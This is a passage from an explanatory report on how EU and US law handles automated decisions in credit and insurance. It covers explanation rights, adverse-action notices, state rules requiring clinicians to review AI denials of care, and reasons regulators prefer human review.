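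An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. In the expert's view, the bureau should also give her a list of the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

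The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

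For Ruth, such an explanation might read: "Without the car-loan default on your file, we would have estimated your risk at 4% and approved the loan." She would see at once that the bank had the wrong Ruth Pickering. The formula would have been more complete but probably less useful to her. But this kind of explanation lets the lender choose which change to describe. If the bank had told her only that a higher income would have been enough, that might have been true, but she would not have discovered the mistake.

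Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court decided that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket rule was incompatible with the GDPR.

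The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the ruling came more than five years after CK had won her first case. Few refused customers would pursue a case that long over so little money. The judgment will help most if it changes the explanations that lenders and credit bureaus send in ordinary cases.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may make them. Another would have settled the argument about "necessary" in favour of lenders, by letting a bank rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

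EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also argued that the wider contract exception would give companies much more discretion. The rewording alone might not change many outcomes, because the same three grounds would remain. The new meaning of "necessary" matters more to a lender, because it would remove the most obvious argument against automating every refusal.

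The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, wavered on this. Its first draft, the February *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

In April, the Council's presidency revived a narrower version in an explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It proposed to keep the prohibition but clarify the contract exception in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law. Automation could count as necessary even if it was not the only way to make the decision. The May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept this recital and added that if several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. This limit applies only to the choice between automated methods, so it would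 not require a bank to consider using a loan officer.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament and the Commission come next, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part of the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's tracking site, *Data Privacy Ranking*. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions adopt an agreed text. If the final law follows the May draft, European lenders will find it easier to justify automated refusals, but their customers will keep the right to a human reviewer afterwards.

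### The American duty to give reasons

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 22. A lender's main obligations to a refused applicant come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them.

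Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score. It must give the principal reasons, and the official commentary on the regulation advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must be the factors that actually counted in the decision, even if the applicant would find it hard to see how they relate to repaying a loan.

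The commentary also describes how to find the reasons when a scoring system refused the loan. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 150:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Time in current work | 15 | 30 | 15 |
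| Debts compared with income | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 25 | None |
| Total | 105 | 155 | |

The lender would list payment history first and time in current job second. No person has to review the application to produce this list. The commentary also covers systems that automatically refuse credit because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and requires only that the lender disclose that fact.

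The calculation is harder with a machine-learning model, where the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. Lenders can use statistical methods to divide the difference between two scores among the inputs, but the inputs' ranking can change with the method or the comparison group. A lender may therefore be able to list four reasons without being sure they are the right ones.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, told lenders that they could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give accurate reasons for their decisions. In a 2023 circular, it added that they could not pick the closest item from the regulation's sample list of reasons if the real reason was something else. For instance, a lender that reduced someone's credit because of where they shopped should say more than "purchasing history".

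Circulars explain how the CFPB reads the law and do not create new duties. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain if a circular were withdrawn. The CFPB can withdraw circulars quickly, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing either.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help someone in Ruth's position more directly. When a lender refuses credit because of a bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The bureau then normally has 30 days to investigate. If Ruth lived in the United States, she could therefore get the other woman's car loan removed from her file. But neither law would entitle her to have anyone at the bank reconsider the refusal, so she would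 have to apply again, and the same software would quite possibly assess her new application.

### Upstart as a test case

Upstart fully automates most of its loans, and federal law does not require it or its partner banks to involve a loan officer in any of them. If the software refuses someone, the lender must send the same notice, with equally specific reasons, as a bank whose staff read every file.

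The CFPB knew how Upstart worked, and in 2017 it gave the company a "no-action letter", which said its staff did not intend to take action over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart shared information about its results, some of which the CFPB published in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model did, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Upstart ran this comparison itself, and the traditional model was a benchmark built for the test, so the figures do not show what human underwriters would have done. In 2022 the company asked the CFPB to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without waiting for the agency to review each change.

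Civil rights groups were less satisfied. Upstart's model used information about applicants' education, and critics argued that this could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. The law firm found a significant gap between the approval rates of Black and white applicants. It looked for an alternative model that would narrow the gap, but it and Upstart could not agree whether such a model would be accurate enough to use.

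In the EU, Upstart would need to qualify for one of the three exceptions and give its customers access to a human reviewer. The SCHUFA judgment might also make Upstart responsible for the automated decision, because banks rely on its assessments. Its business could probably continue under the contract exception, especially if the Omnibus widens that exception. The main extra cost would be a team with the knowledge and authority to reconsider refusals. Newer laws, including the EU AI Act, Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's privacy rules, also affect automated lending.

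### Human discretion as a discrimination risk

American bank examiners have long seen employees' freedom to depart from a lender's rules as a discrimination risk. The federal banking agencies' 2009 fair-lending examination procedures list warning signs of possible discrimination, including vague or subjective lending criteria, unclear guidance on exceptions, poor records of why staff made them, and a high rate of overrides, where employees depart from the credit score's result. The procedures also warn against giving loan officers broad discretion over pricing, particularly if they earn more by charging more.

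Loan officers can discriminate even if they override a credit score only to approve people it would have refused. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants all score just below the pass mark. Officers phone some of them, hear a good explanation for a missed payment and approve the loan. If they do this for 20 of the white applicants and 8 of the Black applicants, the lender has treated similar people differently. The officers might simply have found it easier to talk to people like themselves.

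The best-known cases concern prices. In 2011 the mortgage lender Countrywide agreed to pay $335 million to settle a US Justice Department case. The department said Countrywide had let its employees and brokers depart from the price justified by a borrower's credit risk, and that more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers had paid more than similar white borrowers or ended up with riskier loans. A fixed formula would have prevented thousands of people from adding their own adjustments, though it would not have guaranteed fair prices.

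Regulation B gives statistical systems slightly more freedom than people to consider age. A lender with a properly validated scoring system may use age as a predictive factor, as long as it does not count old age against an applicant. A lender that relies on human judgement may consider age only where it is relevant to a specific aspect of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will fall at retirement.

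In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. In November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Uneven overrides remain a problem even without it, because the Act also prohibits treating similar applicants differently on account of race.

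Human review can still be a good idea. The examiners are concerned about exceptions that nobody defines or records. A reviewer creates little fair-lending risk by correcting Ruth's mixed-up file if they write down what was wrong and would do the same for anyone else. Approving applicants because they sound reliable on the phone creates much more risk, but the bank's statistics would count both as overrides.

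### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell faulted both the software and the staff of Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle her allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

The attorney general objected to a factor in Earnest's model called the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students fail to repay their loans. This factor lowers a graduate's score if others from the same college have defaulted, even if the graduate has never missed a payment. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest had also used a rule that automatically rejected certain applicants because of their immigration status, and a loan officer applying that rule by hand would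 have rejected the same people.

The complaint about human involvement was that Earnest had trained its models on people's arbitrary, discretionary decisions. A model trained this way learns to predict what an underwriter would have decided, not necessarily whether the applicant would repay. If underwriters were harsher on some groups, the model can repeat that pattern for every later applicant, including those no underwriter reviews. Replacing the underwriters with the model would then make decisions more consistent but no fairer.

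The attorney general also faulted the reasons Earnest gave applicants for refusing them. The settlement required the company to set up a system for governing its models, with written policies, regular fair-lending tests and records of how it used the models, and to report to the state on its compliance.

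## May an insurer let software deny a claim?

Many US health insurers are barred from denying a treatment without human review, although US lenders may refuse a loan without anyone reading the application. At least seven states have passed laws that let software approve a treatment but require a doctor or another qualified professional to deny one on medical grounds. Property and motor insurers face looser rules, and a federal law prevents states from regulating many employees' health plans.

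### Approving by software, denying by hand

Utilization review is a health insurer's check of whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore covered. Insurers do it before, during or after treatment, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from the US health policy organisation KFF. The check before treatment is called prior authorization.

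Suppose a doctor in Chicago asks an insurer to cover an MRI scan of a patient's knee, and the insurer's criteria call for six weeks of physiotherapy first. If the insurer's software finds the physiotherapy in the patient's records, it approves the scan within seconds. If it finds none, the patient may have skipped the physiotherapy, but the doctor may also have mentioned it in a note that the software missed, or the knee may be locked, which would make exercises pointless. In Illinois the software can't deny the request itself and has to pass it to a clinician, who can approve or deny it.

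Insurers report the same split. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations and only 12% to deny them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). These figures probably understate how much software contributes to denials, because an insurer whose software picks out doubtful requests for a nurse to read could truthfully answer that it uses AI only for approvals.

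Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical questions. The pledge was voluntary, so a patient whose insurer breaks it may have no legal claim.

### What the state laws require

By mid-2026 at least 12 states had passed laws on health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions. Three lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight describe the newest ones in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). The laws differ most in what they require for a denial:

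| Main rule on denials | States |
|---|---|
| A qualified professional must make, review or approve the denial | Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Utah, Washington |
| The insurer may not use AI to deny | Maryland, Texas |
| AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Nebraska |
| AI may not be the sole basis for cutting a bill to a cheaper category | Indiana |
| AI must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances | Alabama |

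The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Several states combine these rules. Maryland and Colorado, for example, also require the software to consider the patient's individual circumstances.

Small differences in wording can change who may confirm a denial. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may deny a treatment as medically unnecessary. A clinical peer is, broadly, someone in the same profession and a similar specialty as the provider who normally treats the condition. An insurer there could not have an office worker confirm the software's denial of a knee scan. Under a rule that only prevents AI from being the "sole basis" for a denial, the insurer could at least argue that the office worker's agreement was a second basis.

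Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved may make that determination. The law covers delay because an insurer that could not deny a request automatically might otherwise leave it pending automatically, and a patient who gives up after two months has had much the same result as one who received a denial.

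Arizona's HB 2175 requires a health care provider to review the case independently before the insurer denies it. According to Silverboard and colleagues, Utah's SB 319 goes further and requires professionals to use their own medical judgement, separate from the AI's recommendation. That aim is sensible but hard to enforce, because the denial letter would look the same whether the doctor reached the software's conclusion independently or simply accepted it.

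Colorado's HB 26-1139, *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), expressly allows AI to help with "expedited approvals". Insurers may not use AI output alone to deny coverage on medical grounds "without human review and approval of the denial by a licensed clinician" or another suitable professional. Here too, the reviewer must be competent in the particular clinical issues. But the word "approval" allows software to draft the denial and a clinician to sign it, so the protection depends on how carefully the clinician reads the file.

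The Colorado law also requires the software to use the patient's medical history, the circumstances the doctor has described and other relevant records, as far as they apply. The software may not rely solely on data about groups. For example, the fact that most patients go home three days after an operation cannot by itself justify ending one patient's cover on day three.

Some states let regulators monitor insurers. Texas's insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time. Insurers in Washington State must report how many prior authorization requests they deny with AI's help. Insurers in Maryland must report every quarter how many adverse decisions they make and whether they used AI or other software, and the state's commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in denials. These counts would be more useful alongside the share of denials overturned on appeal, because a rise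 in denials does not by itself show that the denials were wrong.

### Denials the laws do not cover

Most of these laws cover only medical necessity. An insurer can also deny a claim because the policy excludes the treatment, the patient used the wrong hospital or a form is missing. KFF notes that the new rules do not necessarily apply to such administrative decisions. These decisions account for most denials in at least one large market, the plans sold through HealthCare.gov. According to federal data, insurers there cited medical necessity for only about 6% of the in-network claims they denied in 2023.

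Some administrative denials need no judgement. If a policy excludes cosmetic dentistry and the bill is for tooth whitening, a clinician would add little. Others are closer to medical decisions than they look. If a policy excludes "experimental" treatment, whether a new cancer drug is covered can depend on the patient's tumour and the latest trials. An insurer that classifies this question as administrative may be able to avoid having a clinician review it.

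Indiana's HB 1271 restricts downcoding, another way for insurers to pay less without denying a claim. For example, a doctor bills for a long, complex appointment, and the insurer pays for a short, simple one. Insurers may not downcode a claim based on AI's output alone, and a health professional must first review the patient's medical record. The law also bars doctors and hospitals from submitting AI-prepared claims unless the provider or a billing professional has reviewed them. Hospitals now use AI to find billing codes that pay more, and insurers use it to find reasons to pay less, so requiring human review on both sides makes some sense.

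### Medicare

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Many members choose Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private insurers to provide the cover.

Since January 2024, a federal rule has allowed Medicare Advantage plans to use algorithms in coverage decisions, but plans must judge medical necessity by "the circumstances of each specific individual". A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity. In 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gave the example of software that predicts how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. A plan may use the prediction, but it may not end the care because of that prediction alone. If the software predicts 17 days for a woman with a broken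 hip, someone still has to check on day 17 whether she can manage at home.

In November 2024, CMS proposed to go further and require plans to provide services equitably, whether people or automated systems made the decisions. The final rule of April 2025 left out this requirement. Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes, has an older safeguard that does not mention AI. Its managed care plans must have "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny a service.

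The federal government is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, the part it runs itself, which has seldom required prior authorization. A pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies check requests for these services with AI and other tools, and a licensed clinician must review a request before the company refuses it.

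So the government has kept the rule in its own programme that software may approve a claim but only a human may deny one. But it pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to prefer denials, and they employ the clinicians. CMS adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work, which may weaken the incentive but not remove it. Outsiders have had trouble finding out how the tools work, and KFF reports that attempts to get information about them have ended in litigation.

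### Employers' self-insured plans

Most Americans with employer health insurance belong to a self-insured plan, in which the employer pays the medical bills from its own funds and hires a company, often a large insurer, to process the claims. The employee's card may carry the insurer's name, so many people probably don't know which kind of plan they have.

Whether an employer buys insurance or insures itself determines which law applies. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides most state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans. It exempts state insurance laws but does not let a state treat a self-insured plan as an insurer. For example, suppose doctors request the same back operation for two neighbours in Denver in February 2027. One neighbour works for a bakery that buys a policy from an insurer, and the other works for an airline that insures itself and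 hires the same insurer to handle claims. Colorado's new law requires a competent professional to approve a denial for the bakery's employee, but the airline's employee probably has no such protection.

ERISA does give that employee a right to a "full and fair" review. If the plan denies a claim on medical grounds and the employee appeals, the plan must consult a suitably trained health professional who took no part in the first decision. Article 22 of the GDPR similarly guarantees human review only after an automated refusal and only to those who ask for it. The employee can then take a medical dispute to an independent external reviewer. According to KFF, the Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has not yet explained what "full and fair" means when AI is involved.

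One of the department's cases suggests that ERISA can still apply to an automated denial. In 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for about 2,000 self-insured plans. It alleged that UMR had for years denied every claim for urine drug tests without checking whether the individual patient needed one, and had denied emergency-room claims by looking only at the diagnosis code. The code alone can be badly misleading, because someone who goes to hospital with chest pain may turn out to have indigestion but was still right to go.

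The department argued that UMR had broken ERISA's claims rules and its duty to act in the members' interests. UMR settled for about $20 million, which went into a fund for people with wrongly denied claims. As KFF points out, the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. A fixed rule that matches a code to a denial can lead to wrongful denials, much as simple arithmetic led to wrongful debts under Robodebt in Australia. The department objected to the lack of individual assessment, so its complaint would have applied equally to staff who denied every drug test claim by hand.

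A settlement does not bind other courts, and employees have had little success suing their employers for neglecting their duties over health plans. Much of the protection for people in self-insured plans therefore depends on how many such cases the Labor Department chooses to bring.

### What federal preemption would change

Congress could also weaken state laws for the people they now protect. The Trump administration's National Policy Framework for AI, released in 2026, recommends that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws and replace them with national standards. A December 2025 executive order had already created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court.

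The administration also wants to leave states free to enforce general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. A rule that only a clinician may deny care might count as a burdensome AI law or as ordinary insurance regulation, which states have handled for generations. Much of the new legislation only clarifies how older utilization review rules apply to AI.

If Congress overrode only laws aimed at AI, states could improve a law's chances of surviving by leaving AI out of the text. For example, a law requiring a clinical peer to make every medical denial might survive because it would apply equally to software and untrained clerks. Insurers would then no longer have specific duties to test, disclose and explain their software, but they would still need a clinical peer to make each denial.

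### Cost and delay

An insurer's most obvious objection to these laws is that clinicians are expensive and slow. Suppose an insurer receives a million requests a year, its software approves 800,000, and clinicians spend 15 minutes on each of the rest. At $100 an hour, those 50,000 hours would cost $5 million. Having clinicians review every request would cost $25 million, so limiting human review to possible denials saves four-fifths of the expense. The cost would rise if the law required a specialist for each case, particularly in fields with few specialists.

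The delay is more complicated. Suppose clinicians approve 120,000 of the requests they read and deny 80,000. The 120,000 patients have waited, perhaps for days, for treatment that qualified all along. But if the software could deny requests itself, it would have quickly and wrongly denied theirs, and many would not have appealed. An immediate answer would help only the 80,000 patients whom the clinicians would have turned down anyway, and some of them would welcome a second review.

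The law also changes which treatments are worth checking. If a denial costs $25 in clinician time, an insurer has little reason to question a $40 blood test and may let the software approve it. This spares patients and doctors some paperwork but could increase spending on unnecessary care, which members eventually pay for through their premiums. The Kansas researchers cite evidence that prior authorization can reduce costs without harming the quality of care, although it can delay or block needed treatment.

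In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 61% of doctors were concerned that health plans' use of AI was increasing denials. The survey did not count denials, and doctors' income depends partly on what insurers approve. New reports from Washington and Maryland may eventually give better evidence.

### Property and motor claims

Laws on utilization review cover decisions about medical necessity, so they do not apply to a property claim such as one for a flooded kitchen. In general, US property and motor insurers must follow the same claims laws whether a person or software makes the decision. They must investigate a claim reasonably before refusing it, and they must explain the refusal. An insurer can therefore let software deny a claim, but it has a weak defence if it cannot show how it investigated the claim.

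The home insurer Lemonade shows how hard it can be to learn what a company automates. In its 2020 prospectus, Lemonade told investors that its claims bot paid or declined about a third of claims without human intervention. In May 2021 it faced public criticism for saying that it looked for signs of fraud in customers' videos. It then said that it never let AI reject claims.

The two statements appear to conflict, possibly because the bot declined claims under fixed rules that Lemonade did not regard as AI. If a customer loses a $300 bicycle and the policy covers only losses above $500, the software needs only to compare two numbers. But a company could use the same reasoning to describe a far more questionable rule as "not AI", so regulators need to ask which claims it denies without a person involved, whatever technology it uses.

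Automatic payment has risks too, though they fall mainly on the insurer. A fraudster who learns what the software accepts can submit the same false claim hundreds of times. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that AI agents which route and pay claims need some of the strictest controls. These include limits on what the agent may do, a log of its actions and a way to reverse them.

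Some legislators want to extend the health insurance rule to other kinds of insurance. Florida's HB 527 proposed that a qualified person make any decision to deny a claim, but Silverboard and colleagues' review of state health insurance laws passed in 2026 includes no such Florida law.

Colorado has chosen weaker protection for insurance decisions in general. Under its SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, a consumer who receives an adverse decision from a covered automated system can correct the data and request meaningful human review (Oliveri, Mulrow-Peattie and Eisenberg, 2026, *AI Governance Expectations on the Rise for Insurers Amid New Regulatory Activity*). A clinician will therefore review a patient's medical denial before it takes effect, while a driver whose repair claim is refused may have to request human review afterwards.

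Other states are still working out their approach. California's insurance department is asking insurers how they use AI and plans a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). In December, Connecticut proposed requiring insurers to continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have a way to halt any unauthorised action it takes (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). The halting requirement resembles a human on the loop, since the system could keep deciding claims until someone stopped it.

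### The NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire

For property and motor insurance, the closest thing to a common American standard is a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in 2023. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin covers every type of insurance that states regulate, at every stage from pricing to claims.

The bulletin does not require a person to make the decision to deny a claim. It says that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, and that insurers should have a written programme for managing AI. The controls should be stricter where an error could do more harm, and should take into account, among other factors, how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer could therefore deny small claims automatically and still comply, provided it tested the system, kept records and met the ordinary claims laws.

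To check whether insurers do this, the NAIC developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions for state examiners. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that industry trade groups criticised it heavily. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026. The NAIC later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. It is not a certification, a rating or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

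The September 2026 draft of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts. An insurer first counts its AI systems and lists what they do. Examiners can then ask about its management of AI, its high-risk models and the data they use. For systems that affect consumers directly, the insurer should explain whether there is a human in the loop, how it finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The question about staff is useful because an insurer could keep human review but dismiss two-thirds of its reviewers, which may leave those who remain very little time for each claim.

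The draft sorts models by how much of the decision they leave to people. "Automation" involves no human intervention, "augmentation" suggests an answer to a person who decides, and "support" provides information without suggesting an answer. Both automation and augmentation can count as having a direct effect on consumers, so an insurer cannot keep its claims model out of the examination by having an employee approve the result.

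One weakness of the draft is that each insurer sets its own criteria for high-risk models. One insurer might include any model that can deny a claim, and another only those that affect large sums. Examiners can ask for the reasoning and a full list of models, but they have to know enough to notice what the insurer has classified as low risk.

*AI Risk Evaluation Supplement – Summary of Changes* (NAIC) lists several changes the NAIC made after the pilot and comments on earlier drafts. The NAIC stressed that examiners need not use every part of the supplement and explained when a narrower inquiry would be enough, which should reduce the work for companies with simple systems. It also added questions about how insurers can explain a model's results and how they supervise outside suppliers, which may increase the work for companies that buy complex models.

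Regulators will need more than an insurer's assurance that a human is involved. According to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Imsirovic told them that the most consistent answer he gets from insurers about AI governance is that a human is in the loop, but that he had not seen much documentation to support it. He suggested that a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process.

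The working group planned to finish the questionnaire in time for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting in Dallas on 14–17 November 2026. Adoption would give examiners a shared set of questions. But the questionnaire is optional and each state can change it, so it would not create a national rule on who may deny a claim.

### Europe

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, issued a comparable opinion in August 2025. It covers AI that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. In insurance, the Act's high-risk class includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so EIOPA's opinion is more relevant to most claims software.

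The opinion explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI and adds no new legal duties. Insurers should match their controls to the risk, keep records, be able to explain results and arrange human oversight. Like the NAIC's bulletin, it lets insurers decide where to involve people and does not require a person to make the decision to deny a claim.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers insurers as well as lenders, and an insurer that refuses claims automatically would most likely rely on the contract exception. A motorist in Lyon whose insurer automatically refuses to replace a stolen car could therefore demand human review, but might have to go without a replacement until the reviewer reached the case.

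## Why do regulators accept human review more readily than full automation?

Regulators and legislators have several reasons for preferring human review, but their rules rarely state which applies. Older laws assume that a person makes the decision. A person can also answer questions, lose a licence, notice something missing from the file or listen to an objection. Most of these reasons support involving a person somewhere, but few support having someone approve every refusal. US federal lending law contains no preference for human review, and some financial supervisors now doubt that reviewing each output is a good safeguard.

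### Laws written for people

In American insurance, part of the preference comes from laws older than the software. Legislators first required licensed medical reviewers because they wanted to stop untrained clerks from denying care. Many states also license claims adjusters, who investigate claims and decide what to pay. Software cannot hold a licence, so an insurer that automates an adjuster's work may be breaking the law. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price count such implicit requirements for a human as part of the law on human involvement, alongside the explicit ones.

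This explains why regulators find human review familiar, but it does not show that human review is better. Legislators can drop the assumption, and several states already let a preprogrammed system settle claims for lost or broken phones as long as a licensed adjuster oversees it. These claims involve little money and few disputed facts. Where a licence guarantees something useful, such as medical training, legislators have reason to keep the old rule until someone shows that software can do the job as well.

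### Someone to question and punish

Rachel Hor, a doctoral researcher who has worked in insurance and banking, points out in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Regulators' Scary Demand on Insurance AI* that a model "cannot be deposed", meaning that nobody can question it under oath. Hor says regulators want the name of the person who reviewed a disputed decision, but quotes no regulator asking for one.

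A named human reviewer can be held personally accountable, as a case from Arizona shows. In the 1990s, the medical director of the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona refused to approve a patient's gallbladder surgery in advance. The surgeon operated anyway and complained to the state medical board. The director argued that the board had no power over an insurance decision, but in 1997 an appeals court held that it could review his conduct "to the extent that he renders medical decisions". A doctor in Arizona who denies care carelessly therefore risks professional discipline, which may worry the doctor more than a fine would worry the insurer. The threat is weaker in some other states, which don't treat utilization review as practising medicine.

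The reviewer may be the wrong person to punish. An employee who reads 200 files a day did not choose the model, the limit or the workload. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and the law should avoid "scapegoating" the human. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider proposes shifting liability from the people who review AI's output to the people outside the loop whose choices shaped the product. A regulator can question and punish those people too. The need to hold someone accountable is therefore a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person need not review every case.

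### Facts the form has no field for

California state senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law that allows only licensed professionals to make medical denials, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history and needs. Medicare's rule that insurers must consider each individual's circumstances follows similar reasoning.

The same can happen with a loan. Suppose Ruth Pickering's income fell last year because she broke her wrist and could not plaster for two months. The application form asks only for her annual income, but a loan officer could ask why it fell, learn that the wrist has healed and estimate her normal earnings. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending based on documents, roundtables and expert interviews, concludes that handling special cases should count as a separate role for the human in the loop.

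In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts from a man's habits that he goes to the cinema every Friday. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction this week. But Meehl also worried that people would see such exceptions too often and overrule good predictions. Similarly, US bank examiners treat loosely defined exceptions as a discrimination risk.

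This reason also depends on what the reviewer sees. An officer who has only the form and the 9% knows nothing about Ruth's wrist, so a rule based on this reason should require access to records or to Ruth herself. The reason only weakly supports reviewing every refusal, because most applicants have no unusual facts to report. Those who do are hard to find, since software with no field for an injury cannot flag one.

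### Someone to argue with

In 1990, the European Commission proposed the rule that later became Article 22 of the GDPR. It wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that institutions would otherwise judge a person only by their "data shadow", the profile in a computer file.

The US Supreme Court used a related argument in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York had stopped people's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing. They could object in writing, but the Court thought this was not enough, partly because a written statement does not let someone "mold his argument" to what the decision maker considers important. A web form with a fixed list of complaints has the same weakness. If Ruth were talking to an officer, she could find out that the trouble was a car loan and answer, "I've never had a car loan." The ruling covers government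 benefits, so it gives a bank's customers no right to a hearing.

Being able to argue with someone is useful only if that person can change the result, and reviewers of the newer Australian benefit assessments cannot do that themselves. Even when a reviewer can, the need for someone to argue with supports an appeal after a refusal, as in EU law, but does not require a person to approve the refusal first. However, an appeal only helps people who know they can object and have the energy to do so.

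In 1992 the Commission also warned that involving a human might not help, because the decision maker could give too much weight to a computer's "apparently objective and incontrovertible" result.

### A brake on errors

A human step also slows the process, which gives people time to notice errors. Suppose a credit bureau sends Ruth's bank a corrupted batch of files that makes 3,000 good customers look like defaulters. Software could refuse them all within minutes. Ten loan officers who spend 20 minutes on each file would get through 240 in an eight-hour day, and by lunchtime one of them might ask why so many applicants had the same car loan. The Australian government removed the human step when it introduced Robodebt.

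Crootof and colleagues list this kind of friction as one purpose a human can serve, but regulators seldom mention it in rules on loans and claims. They discuss it more openly for financial markets, where an error can spread in seconds. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown.

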